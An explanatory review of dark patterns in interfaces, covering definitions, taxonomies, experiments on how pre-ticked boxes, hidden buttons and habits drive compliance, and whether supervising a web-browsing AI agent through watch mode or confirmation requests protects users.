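# Why people comply with manipulative interfaces, and whether supervising an AI agent protects them

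## Manipulative interfaces and the two positions a person can be in

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, deceives or obstructs users into choices that serve the provider against the user's own interests or intentions. For example, an online shop selling a desk lamp for £30 might include a small, already ticked box on the payment page labelled "2-year protection, £4.99". Buyers who want the cover need do nothing, but those who don't have to notice the box, understand that the tick costs money, and clear it before pressing the large coloured button. Anyone who misses one of those steps pays the shop an extra £4.99 without having been asked whether they wanted protection.

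Designs like this are common. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a crawler that browsed about 11,000 popular shopping sites as a customer would, finding products, adding them to the cart and going to the checkout. They counted 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, roughly one site in nine, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true figure must have been higher, because the crawler read only text and visited only a sample of each site's product pages. They also found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns.

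### What counts as a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for "tricks" in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something or signing up for it. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of the field, compared 19 definitions from scholars, regulators and legislators and found that they differ on basics. Eight leave out the designer's role, and ten include neither benefit nor harm. Some definitions don't fit the examples given with them. Brignull's list of tricks includes confirmshaming, where the button for declining an offer carries a guilt-inducing label ("No thanks, I like paying full price"), which is obnoxious but doesn't trick users, because they can see exactly what is going on.

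Mathur and colleagues avoided this problem by describing attributes, one or more of which a design may have. An *asymmetric* design puts unequal burdens on the options. For example, a site might show a prominent button for accepting cookies and put the refusal on another page. A *covert* design conceals how it influences people. The standard example is a decoy, an option included only to make another look like good value. A *deceptive* design creates false beliefs, like a "limited-time" discount that restarts whenever the page reloads. Over 40% of the countdown timers in the crawl either reset or made no difference to the offer. A design *hides information* if an extra charge appears only at the end of the checkout, and it is *restrictive* if the only way to open an account is through an existing social media profile. The 2021 review added a sixth attribute, disparate treatment, mainly for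 games that give paying players an advantage over others. The ticked box on the lamp page is at least asymmetric, and if the price is in pale grey type, the page also hides information.

Attributes describe how a design works on the user. The most thorough scheme for sorting the designs themselves is in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024), which merges ten earlier lists from academics and regulators into five families.

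| Family | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, so that the user gives up | A settings page that takes 32 clicks to turn off all notifications |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays something the user would object to | An item in the cart that the buyer never put there |
| Interface interference | Favours some options over others, or makes the alternatives hard to find | The ticked box for a paid extra |
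| Forced action | Demands something additional before the user can go on | Compulsory registration for a one-off purchase |
| Social engineering | Plays on biases and on the wish to follow social norms | A fake countdown clock |

The 32-click example comes from Baroni, Puska and Pereira's *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026). They prefer "deceptive" to "dark", as Brignull now does, partly to avoid the older word's negative associations. Gray and colleagues keep "dark pattern" because, they argue, no other term in use also covers coercion, which often happens in plain sight. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act also covers more than deception. It prohibits deceiving users, manipulating them, and distorting or impairing their choices. *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act* (Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues, 2026) maps 59 known dark patterns onto those three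 violations.

### Nudges, persuasion and bad design

A ticked box is also the classic nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave that name to initiatives that steer people in a direction while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Their best-known example is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out. Like the lamp page, it relies on people's tendency to stay with whatever is already selected, but the two differ in who gains and how easily a person can leave. Thaler and Sunstein use the word "sludge" for friction that takes people's time or money without good reason. Calling something a nudge is therefore little help in judging whether it is acceptable.

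Honest persuasion is easier to distinguish from manipulation. A persuader appeals openly to a person's conscious judgement, whereas a manipulator subverts it and a coercer overrides it with force or threats. Mathur and colleagues explicitly exclude product photographs and generous returns policies, although both help to sell lamps. A notice that only three seats remain on a flight, if true, is useful to a traveller with fixed dates.

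Some design is bad without being deceptive. Baroni and colleagues call this an anti-pattern and give the example of a link that reads "Click here!" with no hint of where it leads. They distinguish it from a deceptive pattern by intention, attributing anti-patterns to inexperience and deceptive patterns to an intent to exploit. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a paper on how dark patterns affect AI agents, also treats intent as central. Gray and colleagues define dark patterns regardless of intent, which is more useful for explaining why people comply, because a buyer sees the page but not how the company came to approve it. A dark pattern can also get onto a site without anyone having set out to deceive. Companies routinely show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that earns more, and *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter of Brignull's book published on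 deceptive.design, points out that the winning version tends to go live with little further discussion.

The definition is hardest to apply to a default that most users would have chosen anyway. Suppose eight in ten lamp buyers would say yes to protection if the shop asked them. The ticked box saves those eight a click, and designers have long recommended "Good Defaults", forms that start with the values most people would enter. The other two pay for something they would have refused. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes comparing a design with the standard version of the same function, and counting it as dark if it falls short of the standard in a way that benefits the owner at the user's expense. A standard cart holds only what the buyer put in it, so the ticked box arguably falls short of the standard for all ten buyers, but it harms only two. Someone who judges by welfare will weigh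 that harm against the convenience to the other eight, while someone who judges by autonomy, meaning people's right to decide for their own reasons, can object on behalf of all ten. The autonomy objection would also rule out many defaults that nobody minds.

The same pre-ticked box seems to manipulate some buyers and serve others, and to get worse the harder it is to notice and untick. The shop can't defend the box by pointing to how many people left it ticked, because a default can itself produce a majority. When Chile's consumer protection agency tested cookie notices on more than 70,000 people, setting tracking to "off" by default instead of "on" raised the share who refused it by 86 percentage points, deceptive.design reports. To find out what buyers want, the shop would have to require them to choose, with no option selected in advance. Similarly, a manipulation has succeeded only if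 the person ends up with the outcome the design favours and would have turned it down if asked plainly.

### Fast and slow judgement

Explanations of why these designs work usually start from a distinction, associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between System 1, which is fast, intuitive and largely automatic, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. Some psychologists doubt that the mind divides so neatly. A buyer on the lamp page who relies on System 1 recognises a checkout, finds the big button and presses it. Working out whether £4.99 is a fair price given the risk of a broken lamp requires System 2, and few people would begin it unprompted. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual argument that dark patterns suit fast judgement, so people are more exposed when they are hurried, distracted or mentally loaded. This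 explains the ticked box well but obstruction less well, since a person facing 32 clicks may think slowly and clearly and still decide that the job isn't worth it.

### Operating the interface, or supervising an agent

Until recently, almost everyone who met a dark pattern was reading the page and clicking for themselves. Now a person can instead use a GUI (graphical user interface) agent, an AI system that operates websites and programs through their screens, as a person would. The user types "buy this lamp, free delivery" and the agent does the clicking. This makes the user a supervisor, someone who watches, approves or stops the actions of an automated system.

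OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how Operator, the company's early web agent, worked. The model received a screenshot, reasoned in words about the next step based on what it had seen and done so far, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. It then received a new screenshot showing the result, and repeated the cycle until it judged that it had finished or needed the user. Anthropic's browser agent also takes screenshots of the active tab. Other agents read the page's underlying code, a structured list of every heading, box and button.

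The two methods expose an agent to different mistakes. In the code, the protection box is one entry among hundreds, marked as "checked", and its small size matters little. In a screenshot, it is as small and pale as it would be to a person. Tang and colleagues note that agents that read the code tend to go through a page in code order, whatever stands out visually, while agents that use screenshots may focus on a bright button and overlook a faint opt-out link. An agent can therefore miss things a person would catch, and in principle the reverse could also happen.

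Supervision comes in two main forms. In *watch mode*, the supervisor follows the agent's work as it happens. OpenAI required Operator's users to do this on particularly sensitive sites, such as email. Tang and colleagues use the term for a minimal setup in which a person can watch the agent's actions and approve or veto them. With a *confirmation request*, the agent pauses before a consequential step, such as submitting an order, and asks for permission. Some agents also hand the browser back when a site requires a password, which briefly puts the supervisor back in the position of an ordinary user.

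The products change quickly, but they still ask users for confirmation. OpenAI folded Operator into a successor and then withdrew that too. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs people to ChatGPT Work, which has its own cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users approve access to a website if ChatGPT asks, follow progress in the conversation and review any requests for confirmation. OpenAI advises checking the website, item, price and proposed action before agreeing. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the default setting for site access is "Always ask", that users can choose automatic approval instead, and that consequential actions need separate confirmation either way.

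Shopping works similarly. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can buy things through a payment feature called Wallet, but the user must approve each purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Wallet to US subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Visa expects most purchases by agents to go through a similar approval at first (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI too says it expects users to delegate more over time.

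The form of supervision determines what the supervisor can notice. In watch mode, they can see the lamp page, including the ticked box. With only a confirmation request, they may get a summary, perhaps one lamp and a total of £34.99, and will notice the extra charge only if they remember that the lamp cost £30. If the agent also agreed to advertising cookies, that consent has no price and probably wouldn't appear in the summary. OpenAI presented both safeguards as protection against the model's own mistakes, including those that malicious instructions on a web page might cause. A shop that profits from a ticked box is a different problem, because the agent can use the page exactly as designed and still leave the user worse off.

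Manipulation might be less likely to succeed when a person supervises an agent instead of using the interface directly, since a supervisor no longer has to fill in the form and can spend that attention on checking. But the supervisor may also see less of the page, see it later, and have a new "Approve" button to press. Tang and colleagues compared people in both positions and found mixed results.

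## Cognitive shortcuts, and the rival explanation from effort

Whether supervising an agent protects people depends partly on why they comply when they are on their own. The usual explanation is that dark patterns exploit cognitive shortcuts. A cognitive shortcut, or heuristic, is a quick rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information, such as "leave the settings as they are" or "buy the brand you've heard of". A cognitive bias is a systematic error, which often arises when a shortcut leaves out information that matters. Someone who leaves the factory settings on a new washing machine alone is probably right to, but a buyer who follows the same rule and leaves the protection box ticked on the lamp page wastes £4.99 if they didn't want the cover.

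### Why shortcuts usually work

Examining every choice in full would take more time than most choices are worth, so people use shortcuts. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that ignoring information can also make a judgement more accurate. With one rule he studied, "take the best", a person guessing which of two cities is larger uses only the most reliable clue on which the cities differ, such as whether each has a top football team. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared the rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every clue, the rule often predicted new cases at least as well. A method that uses every clue also picks up chance patterns in the data it learned from, and these don't carry over to new cases.

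A biased rule can also be the right one when some mistakes do more harm than others. Jumping back from a stick that looks like a snake wastes a second, while failing to jump back from a real snake could be fatal. *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (Mildner, Inkoom and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that a biased judgement can lead to better decisions under uncertainty than an unbiased one.

Gigerenzer argues that whether a rule is good depends on the setting where someone uses it. A washing machine's factory settings are usually safe to keep because the manufacturer wants the machine to wash clothes properly. The lamp shop also chose a default, but it earns money when the default is wrong for the buyer. Shortcuts leave people open to dark patterns because the company designing the page can make a normally reliable rule give the wrong answer.

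### From designs to shortcuts

Earlier work, including the crawl by Mathur and colleagues, had only tentatively linked particular designs to particular biases. Mildner and colleagues held four focus groups with 15 experts, some on dark patterns and others on psychology or cognitive science, and built a three-stage model from the discussions. In the first stage, a designer addresses a bias, knowingly or not, and strikes some balance between leaving users free and coercing them. In the second, people use the interface and it exploits the bias. In the third, users live with the consequences, which raises the question of who is responsible. On the lamp page, a designer ticks the box in advance because doing so increases sales, a buyer leaves it ticked, and a week later the buyer finds the charge and blames themselves for not looking.

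The model organises expert opinion, and Mildner and colleagues didn't test it on users. The experts disagreed about how much it covers. One called a cognitive bias "a necessary component" of a dark pattern, while another said slipping items into a basket or hiding costs is just "outright lying". The second expert has the better case, because a buyer who can't see a charge will miss it with or without a bias. Most other common designs seem to depend on a shortcut, though not all on the same one.

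People tend to keep a pre-selected option, which psychologists call the default effect. A default looks like a recommendation, and often it is one. A ticked box also makes the buyer seem to be giving up protection rather than choosing not to add it, and people generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Mildner and colleagues give the example of privacy settings that allow data collection until the user changes them.

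Scarcity claims draw on the reasonable idea that a good offer may not last. A shopper who reads that three lamps remain starts to think about whether she can still get one instead of whether she wants one. A countdown strengthens the effect by leaving her less time to check the price. Social proof relies on the rule of doing what many others have done, since they may know something. An offer that 1,657 people have accepted sounds popular, but the number means little without the number who declined. It would be most of the people who saw the offer if 2,000 did, but less than 2% of them if 100,000 did.

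Visual prominence works because designers normally use a large, bright button for the step that most people need next. Users learn this and stop reading the alternatives. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) connects prominent buttons with salience, the pull of attention toward whatever stands out, and with anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first thing one sees.

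They connect confirmshaming with framing, where people choose differently depending on how the same options are described. A button labelled "Decline" and one labelled "I don't care about protecting my data" do the same thing, but to press the second, the user has to accept an unflattering description of themselves. The shortcut is probably to pick the answer that a sensible person would give. It can't be a failure to notice, because the user can see all of this.

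Burying information works because people skim. They read headings, large print and buttons and skip the small print, which is rarely worth their time. If a page has "one month free" in the heading and the monthly fee in grey type at the bottom, a skimming reader learns about the free month but not the fee.

The mapping is less convincing for obstruction. Zac and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting to explain the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to give present costs and pleasures too much weight against future ones, so a subscriber keeps putting off the tedious cancellation until next month. This bias may cause the delay, or cancelling may not be worth the effort, as with the 32-click settings page.

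### How strongly the designs work

Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019), published what they describe as the first public evidence of how well dark patterns sell things. They surveyed 1,963 American adults online about privacy, weighting the sample to match the census. At the end, they told all the participants that their answers showed a heightened concern about privacy, and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for an identity theft protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. It didn't exist, but until the researchers explained this afterwards, participants had reason to think their own money was at stake.

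The control group saw two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". The mild group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, and "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason, mostly from a list of weak ones. The aggressive group started with the same two screens. Those who still refused had to go through up to three pages about identity theft, staying on each for at least ten seconds. They then had to answer a trick question in which the button marked "No, cancel" accepted the plan.

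| Group | Accepted, leaving out people who quit | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% (73 of 644) | 11% |
| Mild | 26% (155 of 600) | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% (217 of 518) | 37% |

The two columns differ because some people closed the survey partway through the offer, nine in the mild group and 65 in the aggressive one. Leaving them out makes the aggressive patterns look more effective than they were, since it excludes the people who resisted most. If they count as refusals, the aggressive group's acceptance rate is 217 out of 583, or 37%. This figure is fairer, but it still involves a guess, because the researchers had told everyone they were already enrolled, and people who closed the browser couldn't be sure that this cancelled their enrollment.

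Most people who accepted did so early, including 117 of the 155 in the mild group who accepted on the first screen. Across both groups, that screen alone raised acceptance from 11% to about 21%. It combined a default, a recommendation and the lack of a "Decline" button, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because about 19% of the mild group and 24% of the aggressive group accepted on the first screen, even though it was identical for both.

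Strahilevitz expected a higher fee to make people more careful, but Luguri, a psychologist, doubted it. Tripling the fee made no significant difference in any group. People who accepted were no more annoyed in the aggressive group than in the control group, while people who refused were much more annoyed in the aggressive group. Both results suggest that people who accepted gave the decision little thought. But the fee may have mattered little because the first six months were free, and people who accepted may have been less annoyed because those who did so early never saw the more irritating screens.

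Strahilevitz's slides, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, describe a second experiment in which he and Luguri showed 3,777 people a similar offer with none, one or several of the designs. In the scarcity version, people read that only three trial memberships remained and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. In the hidden-information version, the price was in small grey type at the bottom of the page. The designs varied substantially in strength. Hidden information and scarcity left people in a better mood than the neutral offer did, which makes sense if they had noticed only the good news. Price again made little difference. When the plan cost $8.99 a month, 19.8% of people accepted, compared with 17.3% when it cost $38.99, a gap that chance could explain.

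The most direct evidence of error came from asking half of the participants, after they had made their choice, whether they would "prefer not to decline" the free plan. A third (33.4%) answered yes, which signed them up. Only half of those who answered yes later said they had accepted, so about one in six of the people asked had agreed to the plan without realising it.

### Who is susceptible

If dark patterns exploit ignorance, education should protect people from them. Luguri and Strahilevitz found some evidence of this. Education made no significant difference to acceptance in their first control group, but among people shown dark patterns, the less educated were more likely to accept. When the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics, this held only for the mild version.

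The second experiment is harder to interpret because acceptance rose more among less educated people but remained lower than among graduates. Among people with a high school education or less, it rose from 7.2% with the neutral offer to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among graduates, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. Strahilevitz treats the larger rise as greater vulnerability, which is right if people's responses to the neutral offer reflect what they really want. But it doesn't follow that less educated people end up with more unwanted subscriptions.

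Zac and colleagues found much weaker differences. They built a fictitious trading platform that offered a financial product, and tested confirmshaming, false hierarchy (one option far more prominent than another) and the roach motel. Unlike most earlier researchers, they asked people who wanted the product to pay for it immediately. The dark patterns affected users in every group, and they found only weak evidence that income, education or age made a material difference. One would expect this if shortcuts are part of how everyone thinks. Zac and colleagues cite survey research by Stango and Zinman, who found that the median American consumer showed 10 of the 17 biases they looked for, and that biases varied more within the most educated group than between the most and least educated.

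The payment step also reduced the effect of the dark patterns. Zac and colleagues conclude that people are most exposed on sites that already hold their card details, where one click completes the purchase. Typing in a card number may have reduced the effect by giving people time to notice that they were buying something they didn't want, or by making accepting as much trouble as refusing.

*A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) covers experiments on whether and how these designs change what users do. The experiments consistently find significant effects, but the size varies widely. The effects are rarely linked to personal characteristics such as age or political affiliation, which is closer to what Zac and colleagues found about who is vulnerable than to the results of the first American experiment. Because the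 effects vary so much, any single figure for "the effect of dark patterns" is close to meaningless, which is a reason to look at what different designs require of the user.

### The cost of refusing

The rival explanation is that people often know what they would prefer and don't think it is worth the trouble. Put simply, a person refuses only if

*value of refusing > cost of refusing*,

where the cost includes time, clicks and irritation. A shortcut account concerns the left side, or rather the person's failure to work it out. On the effort account, the person may judge the left side correctly, and the company wins by raising the right side. The outcome can still be a successful manipulation, because the person would have said no to a plain question.

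The first American experiment provides hints of this. The 65 people who quit the aggressive version gave up their payment for a survey they had almost finished, so they clearly disliked the screens. Luguri and Strahilevitz also suspect that some people gave in on the first screen because they had met such designs before, expected more screens like it, and decided to save time. They say that testing this would require showing the screens in a random order.

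The best evidence comes from a field experiment on cookie banners. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 American users who agreed to install a browser extension. The extension replaced websites' cookie notices with the researchers' own banners and added banners to sites that had none. Where technically possible, it also passed users' choices on to the site, so that they had real consequences. Each participant first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension picked one of six banners at random.

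The baseline banner listed "Cookie Settings", "Accept all" and "Reject all" with no special emphasis. With this version, people accepted all cookies on 65% of visits to the assigned sites and 61% of visits during ordinary browsing. The other banners hid an option behind the settings button, changed the order, or greyed out the alternatives to accepting. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points.

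| Change to the banner | Assigned sites | Ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" behind the settings button | Rejections down 17.8 | Rejections down 9.4 |
| "Accept all" behind the settings button | Acceptances down 46.4 | Acceptances down 42.7 |
| "Accept all" at the top | Acceptances up 2.0 (not significant) | Acceptances up 3.8 |
| "Accept all" at the top, the rest in grey | Acceptances up 3.5 | Acceptances up 3.1 |

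The paper's introduction writes several of these percentage-point changes as percentages, which makes the main result look much smaller than it is. On the assigned sites, 24% of baseline choices were rejections. Hiding the button lowered that share by 17.8 percentage points to about 6%, removing roughly three in four rejections. A 17.8% fall would have left it at about 20%.

Changing the colour and order of the options made little difference, although a shortcut account would emphasise these changes because they affect what people notice without adding any work. The extra click had a large effect whichever option it hid. Hiding "Accept all" reduced acceptances by about 70%, even though most people had chosen to accept. The banner that hid the reject option also put "Accept all" at the top, but Farronato and colleagues separated the two changes and found that the effect came mainly from hiding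 the reject option.

Acceptances rose by only 8.3 points on the assigned sites when "Reject all" was hidden, which was less than the fall in rejections. Some people opened the settings and allowed certain kinds of cookie, and others closed the banner without choosing.

### What the time is worth

A banner took people 7.34 seconds on average during ordinary browsing. Farronato and colleagues value that time at $36 an hour, roughly the average American wage, which comes to one cent a second. Participants visited about 53 different sites a week, so if every site had a banner, the weekly cost would be

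*7.34 seconds × 53 ≈ 389 seconds ≈ 6.5 minutes ≈ $3.90*,

or about $4. Opening the settings added 4.07 seconds, which at the same wage is about four cents per site.

Four cents is a very small price to deter most of the people who would otherwise have rejected cookies. They may have valued their privacy on any given site at less than that. The survey at the end of the study gives this some support, as 21.9% of those who explained why they had accepted cited convenience, although more (38.6%) said they trusted the site. Alternatively, the delay may have mattered little, and people may not have looked behind a button called "Cookie Settings" for a way to reject. Treating the visible options as the only ones is also a shortcut. Because the experiment both hid the reject option and made it slower to reach, the result supports the effort account less firmly than it first appears to.

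Participants' use of the close button is further evidence that more than effort was involved. They closed the baseline banner on 8% of visits to the assigned sites and 22% of visits in ordinary browsing, where they had other things to do. American websites normally treat closing the banner as consent to cookies, but 52.2% of participants believed it meant rejecting them and only 21.7% believed it meant accepting them. Many people who clicked the X were trying to refuse cookies with little effort and instead accepted them.

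Farronato and colleagues modelled users' cookie choices and found that a false belief can make saving effort harmful. They sorted users statistically into three types and estimated how attractive each type found each option, on an arbitrary scale where a one-click rejection scores 0. For the "rejectors", about 18% of users, accepting cookies scored −4.96. If the banner hid the reject button, rejecting through the settings scored −2.65. Closing the banner on the first day scored −0.92 for a rejector who believed that this refused cookies, so it seemed the best option available. But on a typical American site, closing the banner allowed cookies, the outcome that scored −4.96. With correct beliefs, closing would have scored −5.88, and the rejector would probably have gone through the settings.

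The model also gives estimates of what different policies are worth. Compared with the usual American banner, which hides the reject button and treats closing as accepting, a plain banner with the same default was worth $0.60 more per user per week. Correcting people's beliefs about the default added $0.20. Letting people choose once in the browser for every site added another $3.70, mostly by saving time. Choosing site by site would be as good only if each banner took less than 0.64 seconds.

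These averages combine users with conflicting interests, as with the ticked box, where eight in ten buyers wanted the protection. When users closed a plain banner, treating that as acceptance was worth an average of seven cents a week more than treating it as rejection, because most users were content to share data, but it was worth about a dollar less for rejectors.

The dollar figures depend on strong assumptions. The model treats the whole effect of hiding a button as a dislike of clicking, so if some people never realised they could reject, it would count their ignorance as effort. It then converts that dislike into money using the time a click takes and the user's income. Farronato and colleagues also swap the two belief groups when they describe the model, with 52% believing that closing means accepting. If this is only a slip in the text, it changes nothing, but if the calculation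 used the swapped figures, the estimates that depend on beliefs are unreliable. The measured effects of the banners don't depend on the model.

### Objections to the two-system account

Luguri and Strahilevitz describe dark patterns as prompting people to make fast System 1 decisions instead of slow System 2 ones. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh object that mental processes don't come in two kinds. In the two-system account, System 1 is unintentional, unconscious, hard to control and undemanding, and System 2 is the opposite in every respect. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these properties go together, and in some everyday cases they don't. An experienced typist finds the keys without thinking about them, but types on purpose and can stop at any moment. Closing a cookie banner seems similarly quick and almost thoughtless,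 but still deliberate.

Gigerenzer objects that the labels "fast" and "intuitive" don't specify what rule a person is following. He and Arie Kruglanski argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements rest on the same kinds of rules. A doctor, for example, can apply the same rule of thumb instantly or deliberately after long thought. Gigerenzer also objects to treating shortcuts as a second-rate substitute for proper reasoning, since they may work better.

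Defenders of the distinction have given up part of it. Replying to critics in 2013, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defined the slow kind of thinking as thinking that draws heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and that supports hypothetical thinking, in which people imagine possibilities without confusing them with the facts. They said it is usually also slow and conscious, but doesn't have to be. Kahneman presented the two systems as useful fictions, not parts of the brain. He and Amos Tversky wrote in 1974 that heuristics, or mental shortcuts, are generally useful but sometimes lead to serious and systematic errors.

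This dispute matters less to the study of dark patterns than it might seem. "People tend to keep the default" can be true whether or not there is a System 1, and Gigerenzer's emphasis on the fit between a rule and its setting applies rather well to the lamp page. The critics do rule out using speed as a test, because a quick click on "Accept" could come from a misapplied rule or from someone who decided years ago that cookie banners aren't worth three more seconds.

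### Telling a shortcut from a saving of effort

A better test is to ask people what they agreed to. People who were saving effort should be able to answer correctly, while those misled by buried information or a trick question should not. By this measure, about half of the people who agreed when faced with the double negative had made a mistake, as had most of those who closed cookie banners in order to refuse. The test works less well for shaming or social proof, because people can know what they accepted and still have accepted it for a poor reason.

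Varying the price should also help distinguish the two explanations. People who weigh the effort of refusing against the money should refuse more often as the price rises, while those who never look at the price should not. The two American experiments found no significant effect of price, which favours the shortcut explanation. But both offered a free period first, and in the second, 73.7% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the first month. Someone who expects to cancel has little reason to care whether the later fee is $9 or $39. Charging people immediately, as on Zac and colleagues' platform, would be a stronger test.

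An experimenter could separate the two explanations of the hidden reject button by varying delay and visibility independently. One banner would show "Reject all" in plain view but take four seconds to respond. Another would respond at once but put the button behind "Cookie Settings", with a note saying it was there. If people were saving time, the slow button should deter them more. If they were choosing only from what they could see, the note should restore most of the rejections lost by hiding the button.

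An offer to undo the choice would test the same thing afterwards. Suppose the lamp shop told buyers they had paid £4.99 for protection and let them cancel with as much effort as unticking the box would have taken. A buyer who had noticed the box but not bothered to untick it should still not bother, while a buyer who had missed it and didn't want the protection should cancel. If cancelling took no effort, both might cancel, and the result would show only that neither had wanted the protection.

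All of these tests assume that people make some kind of decision about each request, which may stop being true as requests are repeated. Farronato and colleagues' participants closed banners more often as the week went on, and by the third day closing a banner was more attractive than explicitly rejecting cookies in the model's estimates.

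## Habitual compliance

Habitual compliance means agreeing to a request without weighing it, because one has always agreed to requests that look like it. Someone who has accepted a thousand cookie banners, for example, may accept the next one without deciding anything. On this account, buyers on the lamp page press the large coloured button because they have pressed the same kind of button on payment pages for years, not because they misjudge the protection offer or find the box too much trouble to untick.

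Psychologists use the word "habit" for a response that a familiar setting triggers, largely regardless of the person's current goals, because the person has repeated it there before. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) starts from people's tendency to repeat the same behaviours in recurring contexts. For example, someone may reach out of habit for the light switch in a room where the bulb died last week. In everyday speech a habit is anything a person does often, but seeing the dentist twice a year isn't a habit in the psychological sense if the patient has to decide to go each time.

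### How agreeing becomes a habit

A habit forms through repetition, a stable cue and a reward, and cookie banners supply all three. A visitor wants to read an article, a box covers it, the visitor clicks "I agree", and the article appears. The reward comes within a second, while any harm from being tracked comes much later and may go unnoticed, so visitors rarely learn from experience to stop clicking. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a habit as an association in memory between a context and a response. Once the association has formed, the context brings the response to mind directly.

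They defend this against the view that habitual behaviour still depends on goals. The standard test in animal research is to train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food worthless, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. An equivalent test for cookie consent would use a banner that leaves the whole article readable. Visitors who click "I agree" only to reach the article should ignore this banner, while habitual clickers should click anyway. Studies of consent have mostly relied on less direct signs of habit, such as quick answers, identical answers and people's own explanations.

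People respond habitually to how a request looks, so a company can exploit a habit they learned on honest sites. Most of the boxes people agree to are harmless, like the one that confirms a delivery address. A company that wants consent to something worse can use the same position on the screen, the same two buttons and the same word, "Continue". A free trial that turns into a paid subscription could appear in a box that looks just like a cookie notice.

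### One click, five explanations

A website records the same click on "I agree" whatever the reason for it. Someone acting out of habit opens a recipe site and clicks before reading a word, because they have always clicked that button when a grey box with two buttons appears. Someone using a shortcut still makes a quick judgement. For example, a customer installing their bank's app thinks "it's my bank, so the terms are probably fine" and agrees.

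Habituation is the weakening of a reaction to a repeated stimulus. An accountant whose spreadsheet opens with the same notice every morning clicks "I agree" and by lunchtime can't remember seeing it. Fatigue is a decline in a person's ability or willingness to check. Someone setting up a new phone reads the first three permission screens properly but agrees to the twelfth without reading it. In resignation, the person notices and objects but gives in. A parent who dislikes what a school's app does with photographs clicks "I agree" because the school sends messages only through the app.

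Habit and habituation are the easiest to confuse, and they often occur together. Habituation affects what people notice, so someone may stop noticing a banner and scroll past it without agreeing to anything. Habit affects what people do, and can lead them to agree to a request they see clearly. The table lists what one would expect to observe in each case.

| | Response time | If the layout changes | Recall afterwards | If the stakes rise |
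|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Fast from the first request of the day | Hesitation, or a misplaced click | Reports the usual answer, even if this one differed | Little change |
| Shortcut | Fast, but slower if the usual clue is missing | Little change if the clue is still there | Can name the clue ("it's my bank") | A fuller check becomes more likely |
| Habituation | Faster with each repeat, slower after a break | Attention returns | Little memory of the request | Little change unless the request looks different |
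| Fatigue | Slow at first, fast by the end | Little improvement | Better for early requests than late ones | Some recovery |
| Resignation | Often slow | Little change | Remembers the request and the objection | Refuses once the price is too high |

No single sign is enough to identify habitual compliance. A quick response could come from a habit or a shortcut, and people who always agree can report their answer correctly without remembering the occasion.

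### The copying-machine study

The best-known evidence that people comply without thinking comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reported three field experiments on whether people respond to requests without attending to what the words mean. In the most famous one, an experimenter approached people at a copying machine and asked to go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some with an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

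| Size of the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The second row shows that the empty reason had no effect when the favour was larger. Popular accounts usually leave this out and conclude from the first row that the word "because" is enough. Langer and colleagues had expected the empty reason to fail for larger favours, since their hypothesis made an exception for requests that demand effort. But people who start paying attention to the reason when the favour is larger seem to be using a shortcut, something like "grant small favours to anyone who gives a reason".

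The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The rise from 60% to 93% is a rise from nine people out of 15 to 14 out of 15, and an exact test gives about an 8% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated the copying machine request with reasons that differed in content. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it wasn't, such as feeling ill. People responding only to the word "because" would have treated the two reasons alike. Her next two studies did not reproduce the original pattern.

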